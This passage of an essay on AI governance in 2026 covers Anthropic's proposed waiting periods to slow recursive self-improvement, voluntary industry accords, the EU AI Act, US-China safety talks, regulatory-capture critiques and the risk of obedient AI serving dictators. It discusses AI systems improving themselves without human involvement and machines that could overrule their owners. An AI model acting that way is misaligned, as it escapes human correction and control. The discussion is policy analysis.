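- They could not train or use models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14 days, which the mathematician Olle Häggström considers hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that the process runs through six more generations of Claude once it takes off, so 14-day waits would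 add 12 weeks in all. Under the proposed law they would add 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful if people can find a model's faults in that time. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks the industry would get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026).

None of this was federal law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation in Congress had largely stalled, though it may move again after the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

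Six American companies signed the main national agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. They will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep to these dates, some of the most capable builders will be under closer watch than they were in July, but the accord doesn't cover builders who haven't signed it.

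Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. This gives companies that want to sell there a strong incentive to comply. But the Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory.

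Cooperation between the United States and China had barely started. In September, the two governments had discussed a mechanism for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but it wasn't yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while President Trump opposed global rules, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms.

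### Rules that suit the large companies

LeCun has long objected that safety rules entrench large firms. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to an industry's advantage. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. Large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors that rules require, and strict rules on published weights could eliminate their cheapest competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, made a similar charge against Amodei's essay within hours of its publication.

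Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. An exempt start-up could still bear it if large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

Anthropic's lobbying fits LeCun's suspicion only in part. In October, journalists obtained an Anthropic draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, has noted that an industry draft from that month was the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted,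 and that it would also have overridden some state laws. A company trying to burden its small competitors with regulation would be unlikely to ask for so little. But weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones would also suit large companies, so Bullock's complaint is about capture too.

Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official permission.

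A company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. Seat-belt manufacturers profit from seat-belt laws, and the laws still save lives. LeCun is right that someone has to check who benefits, and that rules can end up protecting companies instead of the public. But if regulation drove half of the twenty builders out of business and the rest stayed just as careful as before, the chance of a lapse in five years would fall from 63% to 39%. Ten companies would then hold all the power that twenty had shared. Bengio also saw this danger in 2019 and suggested that no person, company or AI should be allowed to become too powerful.

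### Obedient machines in bad hands

Even if every builder were competent and every machine did exactly what its owner wanted, some owners would want to rule over other people. The argument from careful design doesn't address this case because it is about accidents, and a dictator who orders a controllable machine to suppress his opponents is using it deliberately. His rule wouldn't count as machine domination, though that might not matter to the people he rules.

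Good design could make a dictator more secure. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A perfectly corrigible machine would have obeyed whoever controlled it.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't protect against harm that person intends. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a sensible precaution against a machine starting a war by mistake, but it doesn't stop a leader who wants one.

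Builders could make machines that refuse to help with a coup or with mass repression. They would then have to decide which orders a machine should reject, and a machine that can overrule its owner for good reasons might also do so for bad ones. The more firmly builders fix the refusals in place, the harder the machine becomes to correct. A government could also train its own model without any refusals, or remove them from an open-weight one.

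The fear that the wrong people will control obedient machines also affects how careful builders are willing to be. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a serious reason to stay ahead of them, but builders who hurry are more likely to have the lapses that Bengio worried about. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China down, for example by restricting its access to chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees.

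The two dangers may also combine. A ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with machines no longer has to fear that they will disobey him. But if the machines have a fault that their builders missed, he will have few people left who could help him switch them off.
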